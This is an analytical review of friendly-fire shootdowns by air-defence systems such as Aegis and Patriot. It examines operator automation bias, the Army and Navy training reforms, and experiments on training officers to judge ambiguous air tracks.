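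Several sources of information failed at about the same time. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship's IFF malfunctioned, a helicopter landing reduced the coverage of her main radar, and the carrier group's airborne radar aircraft also had a radar fault. The watch was changing over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the incoming watch did not know about the IFF fault, so they saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. The investigators nevertheless found "multiple data points" from which the watch should have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

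The new operators could have read their screens differently if the outgoing watch had told them that the ship's IFF equipment was faulty. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence even when the equipment works, and almost worthless when it doesn't. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to an account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Task & Purpose also reports problems with Precise Participant Location and Identification, a system through which friendly units share their positions over a data link.

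The crew could also have recognised the jets from the flight plan, since the aircraft were returning when and where the carrier group expected them. But the investigators, as quoted by The Aviationist, found that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strike or the plan for the aircraft's return. Knowing which friendly flights are due is the main safeguard against misidentification when IFF fails, and this crew lacked both that knowledge and working IFF. Going by Seck's title, they may have had about five minutes, more than the captain of the Vincennes had.

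In its summary, the U.S. Navy blames the cruiser Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 on a lack of integrated training between the ship and the rest of its carrier group, weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Task & Purpose reports that the group had fewer chances to train together before deploying than it expected, which hurt cooperation between the cruiser and the carrier's aircrews. According to Defense-Aerospace, the Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of 45 days. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also cites the stress that Red Sea deployments put on combat information centre crews.

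These findings support training crews with the air wing they will operate alongside, because a simulator ashore can teach operators to read a track but not how a particular air wing returns from its missions. Crew members also need to practise backing each other up. On the Vincennes, one officer voiced the correct answer once and nobody pursued it. An exercise could give only a junior operator the evidence against a shot and record whether that evidence reaches the person with the firing key.

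In both naval cases the crews, not the computers, decided that an uncertain track was a target. Given the state of the Gettysburg's equipment, "unknown" was a fair label for the jets near the ship. Exercises in which the computer always gives a definite but wrong label would not cover this kind of failure.

### Missed threats and a false alarm

A crew trained to avoid friendly fire may hesitate over a real attack. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. Early press reports, citing American officials, suggested that the defenders might have mistaken it for one of their own drones returning at about the same time, in which case they would have needed to question a friendly identification. Other early reports suggested that it had flown too low for the base to detect, which would have left the crew with no track to assess.

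In an earlier failure, in February 1991, a Patriot battery did not intercept a Scud missile that struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding reports that the system's tracking lost precision when the computer ran continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Operators could not have seen the error on their screens, but they could have prevented it by restarting the computer if someone had told them how often to do so.

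The best-known case of an officer correctly rejecting a false alarm comes from nuclear early warning. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

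Petrov used evidence from outside the warning system, including knowledge of how an enemy would probably attack. He was also an engineer who knew the system well enough to doubt it. But he later said he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even, and an officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same correct report that night. His success therefore doesn't show how well he could tell true warnings from false ones.

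### Hindsight and unreliable memories

Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the decisive clue. On the Vincennes, the crew had to pick out the altitude figures from dozens of items, in a room where the ship's sharp turn had just thrown books and equipment to the floor. Hawley calls the Army board's finding about the F/A-18 an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the board assumed the director should have noticed evidence simply because it was available.

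The verdict can also depend on the standard that reviewers apply. Crowe judged the captain of the Vincennes by "what was in his mind at the time" and found no fault in his decision. The Gettysburg investigators, as quoted by the Brazilian news site Ubirata Online, called the decisions to shoot wrong "when measured across the totality of information available" to the ship's captain. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Gettysburg's captain might have fared better under Crowe's standard, and the captain of the Vincennes would probably have fared worse under the later, wider one. The wider standard is more useful for training because it draws attention to information that was on the ship but did not reach the captain, and crews can practise passing such information on.

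Crew members can also misremember what happened. Several people on the Vincennes sincerely remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that one of them was recalling its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling. The first official announcement repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside it. First accounts of newer cases also call for caution. When three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, early reports disagreed about who had fired.

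Warnings recorded before an accident are free of hindsight. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and unsuccessfully urged Army developers to be cautious with Patriot's automatic mode. Between September 1987 and March 1988, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, interviewed officials about Aegis tests. It published its report three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. According to Ding, the auditors found that crews in those tests could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the threats. The tests therefore revealed little about how a crew would cope with an ambiguous aircraft at an unexpected moment. Predictable threats could spoil a training exercise in the same way.

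### The errors that crews caught

Accident reports describe uncaught errors, which are only one of four possible outcomes. To measure a crew's sensitivity, an assessor would also need data on the errors the crew caught, the correct labels it accepted and the correct labels it overrode.

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18% that alarmed the Army. The losses were also about one per 20,000 sorties, based on the 41,000 that the Defense Science Board's task force counted in the first month of the war. Neither rate measures the crews' skill, because neither includes the wrong warnings they rejected. Without that number, the losses don't show whether the training was quite good or disastrous. If the crews rejected 18 wrong warnings besides the two fatal ones, they caught 90% of the machine's errors, but if there were no others, they caught none.

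The Patriot system seems to have made more errors than the ones that killed people. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls during the 1991 Gulf War, which he attributes to classification and identification problems in automatic mode. Nobody seems to have counted those close calls, and the Army came out of the war more confident in that mode.

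Luck also determines which mistakes become accidents. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone by mistake, and Ubirata Online reports that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The decision to fire was the same kind of mistake as in the shootdowns, but a miss leaves no wreckage and creates less pressure for a long inquiry.

According to Fogarty's counts, American ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the month before the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of them (83%) and commercial aircraft only two. A crew following those challenges would have learned that the aircraft worth challenging were nearly always military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. One of the challenges also nearly caused a collision, when a British Airways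 flight landing at Dubai turned as USS Halyburton directed and immediately came close to hitting another airliner.

Navies and armies could routinely log every label that a crew questions and whether it proved correct. The log would miss wrong labels that nobody noticed and that did no damage, but it would show how often crews question correct labels, a problem that no shootdown inquiry measures.

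### Software and procurement

Ding argues that inquiries of this kind blame crews for problems that began years earlier. He focuses on the "waterfall" method of software development, in which contractors set the requirements and write the software before operators try it, by which time changes are expensive. In his view, military investigators tend to avoid examining senior officials' procurement decisions. He notes that the official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

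Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA in the 1970s who had served on warships off Vietnam, wanted Aegis to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Operators on the Vincennes therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude at all. With a clear "climbing" indicator, the crew might never have believed the reports that the aircraft was descending, however they had trained.

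Ding stresses that both operators and pilots knew of Patriot's identification problems before the war, and that the Defense Science Board's task force could not understand why nobody had fixed them. He doubts that more experienced operators would have greatly reduced the risk, because they had little time or information to help them overrule the system. Hawley agrees with much of this. He traces the shootdowns to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, and warns against blaming the operators too much.

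The argument against training is weaker for the Vincennes than for the Tornado. The cruiser's consoles displayed the right altitude, and Crist noted that a quick look would have exposed the false reports. Fogarty and Crowe also recommended changes to the displays, so the official inquiry did not ignore design. Ding's selection of cases is also a problem. He examines three accidents involving systems developed with the waterfall method, and one success, the Kabul airlift of 2021, in which developers continuously revised the software with users. But he also says that military software typically follows the waterfall method, so many systems that never caused an accident must have been developed with it too. His cases show how poor design can cause an accident, but not how much of the risk it explains.

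Design and training also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Testers knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and specialists knew that its computer needed restarting, but neither fact reached the operators in a form they could use. Instructors can pass on such a fact in an afternoon, whereas new software may take years. How operators can use it depends on the evidence and time they have, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

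## Observation and interviews in Patriot and Aegis training

The Army's boards of inquiry examined what particular Patriot crews did in the 2003 accidents. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who then commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the force had reached the point where such accidents could happen. Hawley and his colleagues at the laboratory spent several years observing crews and advising the Army on what to change. Another group of researchers later asked Patriot soldiers which problems worried them most.

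### How the laboratory gathered its evidence

During the summer and autumn of 2004 the team read the boards' documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. Hawley describes this as a critical incident assessment, a method that starts from a known failure and works back to its causes. The chain of causes the team identified began with designers who automated functions without deciding what the operators would still do, and ended with crews who trusted the machine too much.

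Working backwards from friendly-fire incidents is a good way to find possible causes, but it doesn't measure their effects well. Batteries that never fired at a friendly aircraft used the same schools and personnel system, so they probably shared many of the weaknesses.

Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, the team followed a unit preparing to test new Patriot software, which the Army intended to fix many of the problems of 2003. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) report that the unit completed its training events, but its individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. This was a better opportunity for the researchers because they saw the weakness before the test and had no accident to explain. However, they followed only one unit and had already told the Army which faults they expected.

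### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, which crews need when things work as they should, from adaptive expertise, which they need in unusual situations. Suppose the computer labels a returning friendly fighter as a missile. A crew with only routine expertise would carry out the engagement quickly and in the right order, which would put the fighter in more danger. A crew with adaptive expertise might notice that the track is too slow for a missile, remember that a strike group is due back, and hold fire while someone checks with the battalion.

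The researchers would keep routine training, since crews must be able to operate a console before they can improvise at it. They object to teaching the air battle like equipment setup. Setup follows a fixed sequence, so an evaluator can check each step against a time limit, but an air battle has many acceptable sequences. One crew might discover a wrong label by comparing the track's speed with its supposed type, and another by asking a neighbouring unit what its radar shows. An evaluator with a checklist could mark one of these crews down for a sensible action. A trainee could also pass every task and still be, in the researchers' word, "clueless" about fighting the air battle.

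Adding the 2003 accidents to the drills would not solve this. Hawley and colleagues cite the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's observation that an abnormal event becomes routine once it enters a training programme. Crews who have rehearsed the Tornado shootdown many times may become good at recognising that one accident. The researchers estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and game it. They cite no study for the number, but the problem is plausible.

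Automation can also make the early stages of learning harder. Someone learning a manual system can start with easy cases and gradually take on harder ones, but an automated system may give a novice little to do until something goes wrong. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who says that a computer that filters information can prevent novices from seeing the patterns experts use. A trainee who always sees the label "missile" beside a track gets little practice at deciding what the track is. The researchers therefore ask whether operators should first learn in a less automated setting, but leave the question to future experiments.

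### The faults in Patriot training

The researchers list eight "training demons" that they say they saw routinely in Army training. Besides crew drills judged task by task, three of them are closely relevant to whether crews can catch machine errors.

When a course has a fixed length, slower learners leave with gaps, which may well be in the hardest part of the job. Hawley and colleagues want trainees to move on when they reach a set standard, however long that takes.

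Another is unsupervised free play, in which a crew works through a simulated air battle without an expert watching closely. The researchers contrast this with deliberate practice, in which a coach picks out a weakness, sets exercises that target it and corrects the trainee. In free play, a crew might accept every label without checking, encounter no wrong ones, and conclude that it had done well.

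Weak feedback makes this worse. An after-action review that only replays the battle shows a crew what happened, but the researchers want reviews to explain why each decision was good or bad. A crew that fires on a real missile without noticing contrary evidence gets the right result, but the same method could fail next time. Only someone who knows what evidence was on the screen can point that out, and the researchers warn that experienced operators are not always good teachers.

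The rest of the list covers outdated analyses of the job, enthusiasm for training gadgets, classroom lessons about a job instead of practice at it, and the belief that whatever worked for today's instructors will work for their students. Hawley and colleagues also criticise the Army's "crawl, walk, run" approach when instructors use it to keep trainees from making mistakes, since people learn a good deal from failing.

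Most of this fits what psychologists know about learning. But the researchers don't say how many units or sessions they watched, or how often each fault occurred, so a reader can't tell which fault did the most damage.

### Time to qualify

To judge whether the Army allowed enough time, Hawley and colleagues compared its path to a seat in the control station with the path to the same job in Israel and to a similar job at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that of en route controller. En route controllers direct airliners between airports.

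| Position | Time to qualify | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | 4 months of courses, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | 19-week course, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Service as an assistant, officer training, a year as a junior control officer, then a tactics course |
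| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then a 2- to 3-year apprenticeship |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts. They overstate the time enlisted soldiers spent learning to fight the air battle, because more than half of the 19-week course dealt with maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for the air battle. The Israeli courses for both positions covered only air battle operations.

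Most of the gap between the Israeli and US paths concerns officers. An Israeli soldier could become a fully qualified assistant after four months of initial training, at least four months in a junior role and a two-month course. This took at least ten months, about one month longer than in the US Army. Israel then chose its control officers from the best of these assistants and trained them for at least another 21 months, whereas the US Army could put a new lieutenant in the officer's seat after eight months. The longer Israeli path therefore gave the most experience to the control officer, whose main job is to protect friendly aircraft.

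The two benchmark organisations were stricter in other ways too. Junior Israeli control officers did not serve on crews that answered real alerts. Qualified operators took regular hands-on exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. The FAA tested applicants' aptitude before training them and assigned roughly two instructors to each student. A controller who moved to another centre had to start on-the-job training again, because the local airspace was different. Any of these practices could matter as much as the number of months.

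Hawley and colleagues say that neither organisation necessarily has the right answer, and they give no error rates for any of the three groups. Controllers handle real traffic every day and soon see the results of their decisions. A Patriot operator may spend months at a console without seeing a real threat or a wrong label, so a longer apprenticeship would help only if it included useful practice.

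### The 5,000-hour figure

The researchers argue that a Patriot operator needs about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. They took the figure from the psychologist Donald Norman, who gave it as the minimum for turning a novice into an entry-level expert in any complex activity. They also cite Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness, who put the requirement at 10,000 hours, and acknowledge that the number depends on what counts as an expert.

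At 40 hours a week without holidays, 5,000 hours would take about 29 months. Israeli officers could qualify in 31 months, but they spent much of that time on ordinary unit duties, so they must have had far fewer than 5,000 hours of coached practice. Either the figure is too high or the officers were not competent, which would make Israel a poor benchmark. The comparison supports longer preparation than the US Army gave, but not 5,000 hours specifically.

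Later research also counts against a fixed threshold. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined the results of 88 studies. Differences in deliberate practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in performance in games such as chess and about a fifth in music and sport, but only around 1% in professional work. Practice also explained less of the variation in unpredictable activities, for which the researchers gave the example of handling an aircraft emergency. An operator facing a misclassified track is in a similar position.

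Ericsson objected that many of the pooled studies counted activities that had no coach and so were not deliberate practice. The research undermines the idea that a certain number of hours makes someone an expert, but the 1% figure doesn't mean that professional training is useless. If every operator in a unit had practised for the same time, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if none of them could have done the job without it.

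Hawley and colleagues themselves criticise the Army for training people for a fixed time instead of to a standard, and a 5,000-hour rule would repeat that mistake on a larger scale. Their case for coaching and difficult tests does not depend on the hour figure.

### What Patriot soldiers ranked as most harmful

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, 15 of them operators with an average of 2.9 years' experience. Most of the others were trainers and evaluators, who averaged 13 and 10 years respectively. The researchers compiled eight problems from earlier studies and printed each on a card. Each soldier ranked the cards by how much the problem could harm a mission, then explained the ranking. A score of 8 means most harmful.

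| Problem | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 6 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest) | 4.8 | 5 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 | 4 |
| Trouble identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 | 4 |
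| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 |
| Double-hatting (managing the system's settings while also handling fire control) | 2.8 | 2 |

Incomplete understanding of the system ranked first by a wide margin. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about it, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. An operator might know which setting to change after a certain message without knowing what the change does to the radar. When the researchers asked which single skill would most improve supervisory control, eight of the 31 answers concerned knowledge of the system and seven concerned critical or adaptive thinking.

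Most soldiers were less worried about identifying tracks, as long as crews followed procedure, because several people check each identification. They expected trouble when operators knew little about how different objects move, when the main communications failed or when operators had to handle several tasks at once. A wrong label is also hardest to catch in these conditions.

The low score for automation bias is harder to interpret because the Army Research Laboratory had blamed that bias for the 2003 shootdowns. The soldiers attributed the low score to their training. They said instructors had warned so often about the terrible consequences of deferring to the machine that operators would not simply go along with it when deciding whether to fire.

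But someone who accepts a wrong label usually isn't aware of deferring to the system, because the label looks right. The rankings partly support this more worrying reading. Warrant officers, who are the branch's technical specialists, rated automation bias as more harmful than other soldiers did, and Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better may see the danger more easily. Very experienced soldiers also said that operators could still rely on the system too much in matters other than the decision to fire. However, the groups were too small for a statistical test, and warrant officers may worry more simply because they train and evaluate other people.

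The question also makes the ranking harder to interpret. The soldiers were supposed to rank problems by harm rather than frequency. Automation bias had contributed to three deaths, so anyone who took the instruction literally had good reason to rank it high, even if training had made it rare. Many soldiers probably also considered likelihood. They had to put something near the bottom, too. They disagreed about automation bias more than about any other problem, and individual scores ranged from 1 to 8.

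The categories also overlap. Drzymala and colleagues found that automation bias can come from missing knowledge as well as from carelessly accepting whatever the machine recommends. An operator who doesn't know that a faulty component has degraded the radar has little reason to doubt its labels. The soldiers may therefore have ranked a major cause of automation bias first and the bias itself seventh. Both readings could then be partly right, because training may have convinced crews that they must question the machine but not taught them enough to do it well. An exercise could test this by giving the same soldiers a few wrong labels without warning and recording how many they caught and how many correct labels they rejected.

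### Long watches

Experienced soldiers told the researchers that automation bias grows as vigilance fades over a long shift. Drzymala and colleagues note that before they deploy, crews seldom monitor the system for anything like the 12 to 24 hours of a real watch, so vigilance is hard to train at home.

The main obstacle is that errors have to be rare for the exercise to be realistic. Testing one crew on ten wrong labels, at one per 12-hour watch, would take 120 hours of simulator time, with staff to run the simulator throughout. Putting all ten into a single afternoon would take far less time, but the crew would soon learn to expect them. Short exercises can still teach operators to recognise a wrong label, but they can't show whether an operator who is tired and bored after ten uneventful hours will look for one.

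### Seven proposed changes

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

- Evaluators would use standard measures of supervisory skills, alongside outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed the missile.
- Instructors would teach why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, and not just how to operate it.
- Trainees would learn early on how the crew, the system and the chain of command fit together.
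- Teams would talk through scenarios away from the console to practise predicting the indirect effects of their actions, which soldiers called "third and fourth order effects".
- Crews would learn crew resource management, a method from aviation for sharing out work and using everyone's knowledge.
- Crews would also learn which data and messages they need to understand the situation, and where each comes from.
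- Operators would learn one another's jobs before they deploy.

Teaching why the system behaves as it does addresses the soldiers' biggest worry. It is also the change most likely to help with misclassified tracks, because an operator who knows what causes the radar's errors can tell when to check a track more closely. Crew resource management might save time, since many crews work out how to divide their tasks by trial and error during exercises. But the researchers based these proposals on interviews, observation and earlier studies, and did not test whether crews trained this way catch more errors.

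### The Army and Navy approaches

Aegis has close equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, so comparing the two systems can show what difference the organisation makes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared them in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They conclude that the Army organised its crews to favour the machine's decisions, while the Navy organised its crews to favour human decisions.

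The evidence on the Army includes 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement Patriot's default, drill-based training, and confidence left over from the 1991 Gulf War. On Aegis ships, by contrast, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned sailors in a 1991 training manual that their IFF equipment might be faulty.

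The same passage of that manual undermines the contrast. It instructed crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no IFF reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A sailor following that rule would doubt the equipment and still treat a missing reply as evidence of hostility, so a friendly jet with a broken transponder would be no safer. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show how that crew had trained.

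Kahn and colleagues themselves discuss the Navy's Vincennes accident, and conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. The 2024 shootdown by the USS Gettysburg supports this conclusion, because the crew, not the computer, again made the mistaken identification. Giving people more control over the decision protects friendly aircraft only if they can tell friend from enemy better than the machine can.

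The Army had kept people in the decision. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The outcome depended on how critically that person examined the label.

Aegis crews can have the system automatically delete tracks that meet preset criteria for being false, such as clutter caused by weather. This spares them many false alarms, but if the system deleted the track of a real missile, even a very sceptical operator would have no label to question. Crews therefore need to know which filters are on and what kinds of real target might meet the criteria.

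The comparison shows that two services can use similar machines in different ways. It doesn't establish which way leads to fewer errors, because the services have different crews and face different threats, and Kahn and colleagues had only a few accidents to compare.

### What the Army changed after 2004

The Army first changed the equipment, replacing the 2003 workaround of keeping launchers on standby with a function called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With Weapon Safe on, the system can't engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This makes a misunderstood order less likely to launch a missile, but an operator who believes a wrong label will still consent to the shot. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that such design changes increased the need for training because each one changed how crews had to work.

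Training changed less. Patriot units could practise at a facility that connected all the levels of command involved in an engagement, but its staff often had to give visiting crews remedial lessons first. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School therefore built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, with expert soldiers as coaches, and tried it on members of an operational unit. Hawley called the results positive but gave no figures in Armed Forces Journal. The Army later let units acquire the separate training equipment but did little to reorganise training around coached practice, which his team considered the most important part.

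Some units had their own structured programmes. Hawley and Mares describe one battalion's certification programme, with four stages each of basic, intermediate and advanced skills, followed by training to maintain them. The Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, nevertheless concluded from a later Patriot test that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

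By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had also added more oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. But courses were not much longer, most of the new material had been added to old curricula, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient at managing an air battle.

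Hawley also reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. This is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence about results, and it suggests that crews had learned to handle particular past accidents without becoming much better at handling new ones. Hawley gives no counts, so it is unclear whether such incidents had become rarer.

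None of these studies can show that training changed error rates. The researchers did not publish counts of how many wrong labels crews caught, or how many correct ones they rejected, before and after the reforms. They also had no comparable group of crews trained the old way. The Army changed the software, controls and chain of command in the same period, so even a clear improvement could have had several causes.

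The record of real engagements can't settle the matter either. According to Hawley, the Air Force took over authority for Patriot shots after the loss of the F/A-18, and crews with less freedom to fire have fewer chances to make a fatal mistake, however they trained. The numbers are also small. If the 2003 rate of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements had not improved, the next 11 engagements would still have about an 11% chance of hitting none.

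### Current training and the integrated system

Drzymala and colleagues, who published their interviews in 2019, describe a somewhat later period than Hawley does. By then, instructors repeatedly warned trainees about automation bias, but the Army still taught and assessed system operation mainly as a set of procedures. Evaluators often judged crews by outcomes, such as whether they had destroyed the missile or avoided hitting a friendly aircraft. Soldiers said they needed a lot of further training after certification to learn what the system's behaviour meant, particularly in difficult conditions. Units relied on experienced people to coach others informally, and lost that coaching when those people left.

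The Army has since begun to field the Integrated Battle Command System, which connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other sensors and weapons. Drzymala and colleagues watched three days of operational tests of the wider integrated system and intended their proposals to apply to it as well as to Patriot. But their interviews were about Patriot, so they can't show how well crews now learn to supervise the newer system.

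The new system could make wrong labels easier to catch, since a second radar looking from another direction may reveal that a track is false. It could also make them harder to understand, because operators would need to know the weaknesses of several sensors and which of them had contributed to the track on the screen. The soldiers already ranked incomplete understanding as their most harmful problem when they were working with a single battery's radar.

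## Experiments on training for air defence decisions

The Patriot researchers watched training and interviewed soldiers, but they did not give crews different training and compare the results. Other researchers have run such experiments, mostly with officers judging simulated air tracks. Many of these researchers worked for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that the US Navy began after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

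### The TADMUS programme

The Navy had both the Vincennes and the USS Stark accidents in mind. In 1987, a year before the Vincennes fired, the frigate Stark held fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft hit the ship with two missiles. Training officers only to hold fire would have made another accident like the Stark's more likely.

Earlier Navy programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. According to Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, TADMUS aimed to improve the decisions themselves, using newer research on decision-making, training and displays. Its laboratory linked six personal computers that imitated consoles in an Aegis ship's combat information centre. Officers watched tracks over a simulated Persian Gulf, heard reports from other stations and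 judged which contacts were threats. Many scenarios never revealed a contact's intent, as often happens at sea. This made them realistic but harder to score, because researchers had to compare the officers' answers with an expert's opinion.

### Critical-thinking training

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) presents a training method developed from interviews about nine real incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. Less experienced officers tended to judge a contact by its speed, height, range and heading, while more experienced officers also asked why this aircraft would attack this particular ship and how it could have found the ship.

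The method has four steps, abbreviated as STEP: build a *story* around the current judgement, *test* it against the evidence, *evaluate* the assumptions it needs, and *plan* for being wrong. For example, in one of the nine incidents, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran. It flew low and slowly on a straight course, transmitted no radar signals and did not answer IFF challenges.

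To build a story, the officer assumes his first judgement is right and fills in what must have happened before and what should happen next. A complete story of an attack covers the enemy's motive, the choice of target and aircraft, how the aircraft located the ship, and how it will reach a firing position. Here the low approach from Iran and the missing IFF reply both fitted an attack.

**Test.** The officer looks for evidence that doesn't fit, in this case the aircraft's slow speed, and tries to explain it. The trainers teach this with an imaginary, infallible crystal ball that says the aircraft is hostile despite flying slowly. The officer has to explain how that could be. When he does, the crystal ball rejects his explanation and he has to find another.

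The officer on the cruiser considered four explanations for the pilot's behaviour. The pilot might have been searching for the ship by eye, but then he would have flown a search pattern. He might have known the ship's position from intelligence ashore, but he was not heading directly for her. If he was searching by radar, the cruiser should have detected the signals. Finally, he might have meant to fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely but could not rule out.

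In the **evaluate** step, the officer then asks how much he has to assume to keep believing the story, and compares it with a different one. If the aircraft was friendly, its pilot might have switched off his transponder near hostile territory and forgotten to switch it on again. To believe this, the officer has to assume one common mistake, whereas to believe the hostile story he has to assume a blind attack.

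**Plan.** The officer delayed the engagement but prepared in case he was wrong. He warned the aircraft by pointing the ship's fire-control radar at it. The pilot immediately switched on his transponder, which returned a friendly reply.

Explaining an aircraft's behaviour as friendly can also take extra assumptions. In another incident, over the Gulf of Sidra, a captain decided that a circling aircraft was flown by a friendly pilot with a broken radio who was trying to follow the agreed triangular return pattern. The track did not look much like a triangle, so the captain had to assume that the pilot was flying the pattern very badly. He was right. But both examples come from officers recalling decisions that ended well, and a carefully built explanation could also have led someone to a wrong answer.

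The trainers also teach officers to act at once, without using the method, unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual or doubtful. Less experienced officers often stopped thinking as soon as a contact came within the published range of its weapons. Experienced officers gained time by asking at what range this enemy had fired in the past, whether visibility was good enough for an attack, and what the aircraft would have to do before launching. They also decided beforehand which action by the aircraft would make them fire.

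Context can legitimately change the decision to fire. In one practice scenario, trainees usually held fire as Iranian F-4 fighters approached quickly. When a similar group of F-4s appeared after an Iranian boat had fired on the trainees, most of them engaged, although the rules of engagement, read literally, applied in the same way both times. In detection theory terms, the boat's attack had raised the proportion of contacts likely to be hostile, which justified a different criterion.

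### Two tests of the method

Cohen and colleagues tested the method at Navy schools in Newport, Rhode Island, and Monterey, California. Each officer played the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf, in one scenario before training and another afterwards. The simulator paused three times in each scenario for the officers to write down what they thought a chosen track intended, what else it might intend, which evidence conflicted with a given judgement and what they would do.

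| | Newport | Monterey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 Navy officers | 35 officers, about half from the Navy |
| Comparison | 20 of the 60, who heard a lecture on problem-solving and discussed their jobs | The same officers before training |
| Training | 90 minutes, with scenarios discussed in class | 4 hours, with practice on the simulator |
| Conflicting evidence found at each stop | 1.4 items, against 0.9 without training | 2.6 items, against 1.6 before |
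| Possible intentions listed at each stop | 3.6, against 3.3 (could be chance) | 3.8, against 2.7 |
| Agreement with the expert, one scenario | 77%, against 43% | 81%, against 60% |
| Agreement with the expert, other scenario | No change | No change |

The officers clearly learned to look for conflicting evidence. The difference at Newport was roughly 0.7 standard deviations. At Monterey, the average gain was nearly one standard deviation of the officers' individual gains. The expert, who rated the Monterey answers without knowing which came from before training, judged the arguments to be about as good as before, so the officers did not improve by listing weak points. The share of arguments that relied on the track's past and present motion fell from 61% to 51%.

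The results on accuracy are less consistent. In each test, agreement with the expert rose in only one of the two scenarios, and at Monterey the rise was statistically significant at only the first of the three stops. The Monterey test also had no untrained group. Only 14% of the Monterey officers had served as a tactical action officer, so some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the job and the simulator. The Newport comparison is more convincing because both groups took the same tests.

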